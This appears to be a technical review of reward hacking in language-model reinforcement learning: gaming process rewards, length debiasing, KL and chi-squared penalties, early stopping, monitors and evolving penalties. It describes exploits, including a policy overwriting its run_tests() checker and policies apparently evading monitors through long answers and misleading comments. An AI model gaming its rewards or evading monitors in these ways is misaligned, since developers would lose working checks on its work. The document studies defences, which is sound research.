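Li and colleagues do not report gaming, but a policy could exploit their signal in several ways. It could state a guess in its first segment. If the guess was right, that segment would get nearly all the gain, and the derivation after it would look useless and be penalized. The policy could also write something that makes any plausible answer more probable. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a reminder of that fact could raise the probability of the right answer without any progress on the problem. Comparing the right answer's probability with those of some plausible wrong answers would remove much of this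 credit.

A policy could also exploit the boundaries between segments. SWAP ends each segment at the next new line after its token target, so a policy that stopped writing new lines could merge useless text with useful text. Policies trained on PURE's scores similarly learned to avoid blank lines.

The signal could also discourage useful work without any gaming. If the policy is already confident, a check that confirms its answer barely raises the probability of the right answer, so the check looks wasteful. A segment that rules out a tempting wrong approach also looks wasteful if that probability was higher before the segment. After training, a larger share of segments had positive gains, which Li and colleagues interpret as the removal of redundant steps. But training rewarded those gains, so the share would probably have risen under gaming too. Testing whether the policy still catches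 errors planted in its reasoning would be more informative.

### Removing length from a learned judge

A reward that comes from a learned model instead of a count can still depend on length. Human raters and the reward models that learn from them often favour longer text, so a policy can get a higher reward by being wordy. A designer can try to remove this preference from the reward model. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt, developed for models trained on human preferences between answers.

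ODIN's reward model produces two scores from the same internal representation of an answer:

**r = r_quality + r_length**

The sum of r_length and r_quality is trained to predict which answer people preferred. Additional terms push r_length to correlate with the number of tokens and r_quality not to. The designer then discards r_length and trains the policy on r_quality alone. A longer answer can still score better, but only if r_quality responds to something in the extra text.

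ODIN's separation of quality from length depends on the reward model's training data, and it may fail when a policy moves to lengths that were rare in that data. The quality score could also depend on length even if the correlation between them is zero. ODIN deals only with length, so the quality score could still favour headings, lists or a confident tone.

The idea could apply to tasks such as the one in *How2Everything*, where a language model judged written instructions. It is of little use where a program checks the final answer because, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* points out, such a checker has no learned preference to remove. Any pressure on length then comes from the training algorithm or from a term the designer added.

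## Limiting and detecting gaming during training

A developer may have to train with a reward whose flaws are unknown or too hard to fix. They can still limit how far training moves the policy, watch for gaming, and intervene when it appears.

### What a KL penalty restrains

A KL penalty grows as the policy's next-token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model that training started from. In the version of GRPO that Ahmadi and colleagues used, each token the policy writes adds a penalty proportional to

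**ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref / π**

Here π is the policy's probability for the token and π_ref is the reference model's. The penalty is zero when the two are equal.

The KL penalty depends on how unusual a change is, not on how much harm it does. Suppose training raises the probability of a line break at some point to 50%. Writing the line break then adds 0.02 to the penalty if the reference model gave it a probability of 40%, and 2.93 if the reference model gave it 1%. Structural gaming often exaggerates a habit that the model already has, such as starting new lines, and the penalty does little to stop that. The penalty can also hold back useful behaviour that the reference model rarely shows.

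GRPO subtracts the KL penalty after normalising the rewards. In a group of correct answers, even a structural bonus with a tiny weight produces advantages of around 1, so the penalty has to counteract a full-strength bonus.

### A penalty with a guarantee

A KL penalty comes with no general guarantee, but *Correlated Proxies* derives a related penalty that does. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks quality in the behaviour they have seen, so the paper's definition of a proxy requires only a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the behaviour of a *base policy*, such as the model before reinforcement learning. In the paper, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's level.

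For any policy π that does only things the base policy π₀ sometimes does,

**[J_true(π) − J_true(π₀)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · {[J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π₀)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)}**

J is average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, π₀. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the ratio of how often π does something to how often π₀ does it, averaged over π's behavior, minus 1.

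A developer who knows r can train the policy to maximise the right-hand side. The base policy scores zero on it, so the policy with the highest score can't have a lower true reward than the base policy. That policy may be no better, though, since the highest score could be zero.

The guarantee is weak when the proxy is a paragraph count. This can be shown with the correlation of 0.661 that Wu and colleagues measured between paragraphs and steps, treating each whole answer as one action and assuming that paragraph counts are normally distributed. If the policy learns to write only the half of its earlier answers with the most paragraphs, the average paragraph count rises by 0.80 standard deviations and χ² is 1, so the average number of steps must rise by at least 0.07 standard deviations. If it learns to write only the top tenth, the average paragraph count rises by 1.75 standard deviations,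 but χ² is 9, and the bound allows the average number of steps to fall by 0.75 standard deviations. The number of steps would probably still rise, but the bound has to cover the worst case.

χ² penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. An answer that has become 1,000 times as common enters the KL average as 6.9 and the χ² average as 999. If the proxy has a finite variance, its average can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations. That rules out the failure described in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where a policy gained unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence.

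The derived penalty also compares the states that the two policies reach, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only their action probabilities in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions but drove glucose far outside the healthy range. This difference matters for systems that act over many rounds, such as an orchestrator with sub-agents, but it disappears for a chatbot that writes a single reply, where the prompt is the only state and the whole reply is the action.

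The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. In the chat task, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
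| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not trained |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks. In traffic and glucose control, it kept about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, but in pandemic policy it kept only 11%. For these results, the researchers chose the best of several penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do.

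### Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically why optimizing a proxy can raise the true reward at first and lower it later. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. A reward is a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction earn more of it. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction improves both. When training reaches a wall, it has to move along the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

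In a simplified example, each answer has two coordinates, the number of paragraphs that contain a step and the number that contain filler. A paragraph with a step takes 20 tokens, a filler paragraph takes 10, and the answer can't exceed 300 tokens. The proxy counts all paragraphs, while the true reward counts only steps.

| Point in training | Steps | Filler paragraphs | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
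| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length limit reached | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| End | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

At first, the policy adds both reasoning steps and filler paragraphs, since each raises the proxy by the same amount. Once the answer reaches its length limit, the policy can raise the proxy only by replacing each step with two filler paragraphs.

Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop when

**gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ · ‖R‖**

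where θ is the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and ‖R‖ is √2, so the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the way to the wall and 0.45 along it, so the rule stops training with 10 steps in the answer.

If θ is large enough, the rule stops training before any true reward within that angle could fall. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily during training, the rule stops at the point in the run with the best worst-case result. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection.

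Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Nobody can list every text a language model might write, so a developer can't apply the rule exactly. Both guarantees also require an estimate of how closely the proxy follows quality, r in one case and θ in the other. The developer has to measure quality directly in a sample of answers to get that estimate.

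### Watching for the point where the measures part

A developer can detect gaming as it begins by tracking the proxy, accuracy on problems left out of training, and a second measure of the quality the proxy stands for. Gaming is likely if the proxy keeps improving while either of the others stalls or falls.

Accuracy alone can fail to reveal gaming, as it did when Step Pruner's policy merged its paragraphs. A developer could also have a language model count the steps in a few hundred answers at regular intervals and compare that with the paragraph count. The model's count has to stay out of the reward, as token length does in Step Pruner's stopping rule. Under a reward for longer answers, a falling share of completed answers is another warning sign that is easy to track.

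In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising over 200 steps, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations marked from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In creative writing, the score on a separate test peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8.

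Small declines are harder to interpret. If a model answers 90% of 500 problems correctly, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so one checkpoint that scores a point lower is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen. A decline over several checkpoints, like the one Baldo and colleagues found, is more convincing.

### An audit of a line count

Researchers can also examine a trained policy's answers for signs of a particular exploit. Ahmadi and colleagues did this for a policy trained with the best reward from their automated search, which counted lines of reasoning. The reward gave 3 points for at least three non-empty lines, 2 for two and 1 for one, and subtracted 1 if there was no thinking block. They added it to their baseline reward for correct answers and tags. After 500 training steps, the policy answered 64.9% of GSM8K test problems correctly, compared with 43.8% for a policy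 trained on the baseline reward alone.

| Answers | Average lines | Share of lines with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.13 | Not reported |
| Correct | 6.47 | 63% |
| Incorrect | 5.51 | 51% |

Ahmadi and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting simple padding as an explanation. First, a policy that was only collecting the bonus could have stopped at three lines, which earned the full amount, but this one wrote about twice as many. Second, they argue that padding would have made correct and incorrect answers look alike or given incorrect ones more lines, but correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic per line. These averages imply that a correct answer had roughly four lines with arithmetic, enough to earn the full bonus without its other lines.

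The evidence against splitting is weaker. The reward ignores blank lines, so the policy could not have gained from the empty-line padding that the audit discusses, but it could have gained by spreading one calculation over several lines. If it had doubled every answer's line count this way, correct answers would still have had more lines than incorrect ones. The most useful missing comparison is the line count of the policy trained without this reward. If that policy also averaged about six lines, the bonus probably had little effect on how the model divided its reasoning.

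Ahmadi and colleagues say that the audit can't rule out subtler hacks, and that it applies only to their base model and amount of training. They chose this reward from 50 candidates by comparing results on the same test problems they used to report its accuracy, which probably makes that accuracy look slightly better than it is.

Some failures in the same search were detectable without an audit. One reward subtracted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to stop the model from copying it there. The policy learned to avoid writing the correct number and then guessed, and its accuracy fell to 5.5%.

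### Penalising or discarding suspected gaming

A developer who can recognise an exploit can act on it during training. *Steering RL Training* compares ways of doing this when training Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode turned off, to solve programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, and a flaw in the environment let the model replace that function with its own. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of answers. In every run without an intervention, it discovered the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps and then used it in 79% of its answers to test problems.

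The interventions could also apply to subtler gaming, such as adding line breaks. Two of them use a *monitor*, a program that checks each answer and flags gaming. With a *penalty*, a flagged answer loses as much reward as a correct answer earns. *Screening* excludes flagged answers from training.

The researchers tried three kinds of monitor. The first had access to the full tests and made no mistakes, and they also tried it with artificial error rates. The second was a *probe*, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity. The third was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge. They did three training runs for each combination.

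| Monitor | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | About 0% gaming | 0.9% gaming |
| Probe | 0% gaming | One of three runs learned to game |
| Language-model judge | No run above 20% gaming | Two of three runs learned to game |

With the error-free monitor, both interventions also produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the flaw. The researchers could not explain this result. Less accurate monitors led to worse programming. The judge was right only about half the time during training, although it caught 85% to 95% of gaming, so it must have flagged many answers that did not game the reward.

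Screening did not prevent all gaming, even with an error-free monitor. The policy sometimes solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. The monitor didn't flag these answers, so training reinforced replacing the function, and the policy later did this in some answers without solving the problem correctly. A penalty discouraged gaming directly, but with equally accurate monitors, programming performance was 2.3 percentage points higher under screening than under the penalty.

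An imperfect monitor requires a larger penalty. A successful exploit earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for format, and an ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5. If the monitor catches a share q of exploits and the penalty is P, an exploit earns 3.5 − qP on average. Gaming therefore pays less than an honest failure only if

**P > 3 / q**

When q is 0.9, the penalty must exceed 3.33. The researchers set it to 3, so an exploit still earned an average reward of 0.8, and one of three runs with a 90% accurate monitor learned to game. A penalty of 4 would have lowered that average to −0.1, but a correct answer that the monitor flagged by mistake would have earned −0.5. Training would then have favoured an ordinary wrong answer over the flagged correct one.

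The same calculation applies to a structural bonus. If padding earns an extra 0.3 and a monitor catches half of it, the penalty must exceed 0.6.

Another intervention, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that permits exploiting the flaw, and removes the instruction after training. The aim is for the model to associate the exploit with the instruction. Protection was incomplete and varied greatly between runs, and the prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance most.

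### When the monitor becomes a proxy

Once a monitor affects training, the policy can earn more reward by finding exploits that the monitor misses. In the runs where the policy learned to game the reward, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the first ten steps to the last ten. In one run with the judge, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. In a run with the probe, the policy wrote more code comments, some of which misdescribed the code. There were too few runs to establish that the policy changed its answers in these ways because the changes made the monitors miss exploits. But an exploit that the judge missed earned the full reward, so training would reinforce any feature that made a miss more likely.

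Changing the penalties as the policy changes may make them harder to evade. In Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 recent answers every five steps and looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time. A second, smaller language model checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

**R = R_model − 0.5 · n**

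where n is the number of penalties the answer triggers. The program drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers trigger it any more.

The method produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for creative writing. Some targeted structural features, such as asking several questions at once or inflating a story's length. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic".

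| Training | MindEval, peak | MindEval, final | Writing, peak | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Neither test score was part of the reward, so the gains are evidence that the policy did more than satisfy the penalties. GLM 5.2, the model that proposed the penalties, also marked both tests. The evidence is stronger for counselling because two other language models confirmed the advantage there, while Baldo and colleagues report no such check for writing.

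The penalties also may not have fully contained the gaming. Scores still declined slightly after their peak, and five of the 20 counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, describe versions of the same fault, which was giving patients explanations they hadn't asked for. The proposing model may have described the same behaviour repeatedly, despite a check for duplicates, or the policy may have moved from one version to the next as each was penalised. Tracking how often the policy gave any unrequested explanation would distinguish these possibilities.

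Repairing the reward model in advance was less effective. Baldo and colleagues retrained it with about 15,000 added comparisons that favoured good replies without the listed faults. A policy trained on the new version increased its reward, but its MindEval score again rose and then fell. Most of the faults that emerged were new.

The penalties in these experiments applied only to replies, but gaming affected the reasoning too. In creative writing without penalties, the share of chains of thought that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning. Using evolving penalties against padded reasoning would require a judge to read the chain of thought, and the policy could then learn to hide such patterns from it. A developer could instead use the judge's findings to decide when to pause training or change the reward, without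 subtracting them from an answer's score. Training would then put no direct pressure on the policy to evade the judge, though using its findings to choose among many runs would bring some of that pressure back.
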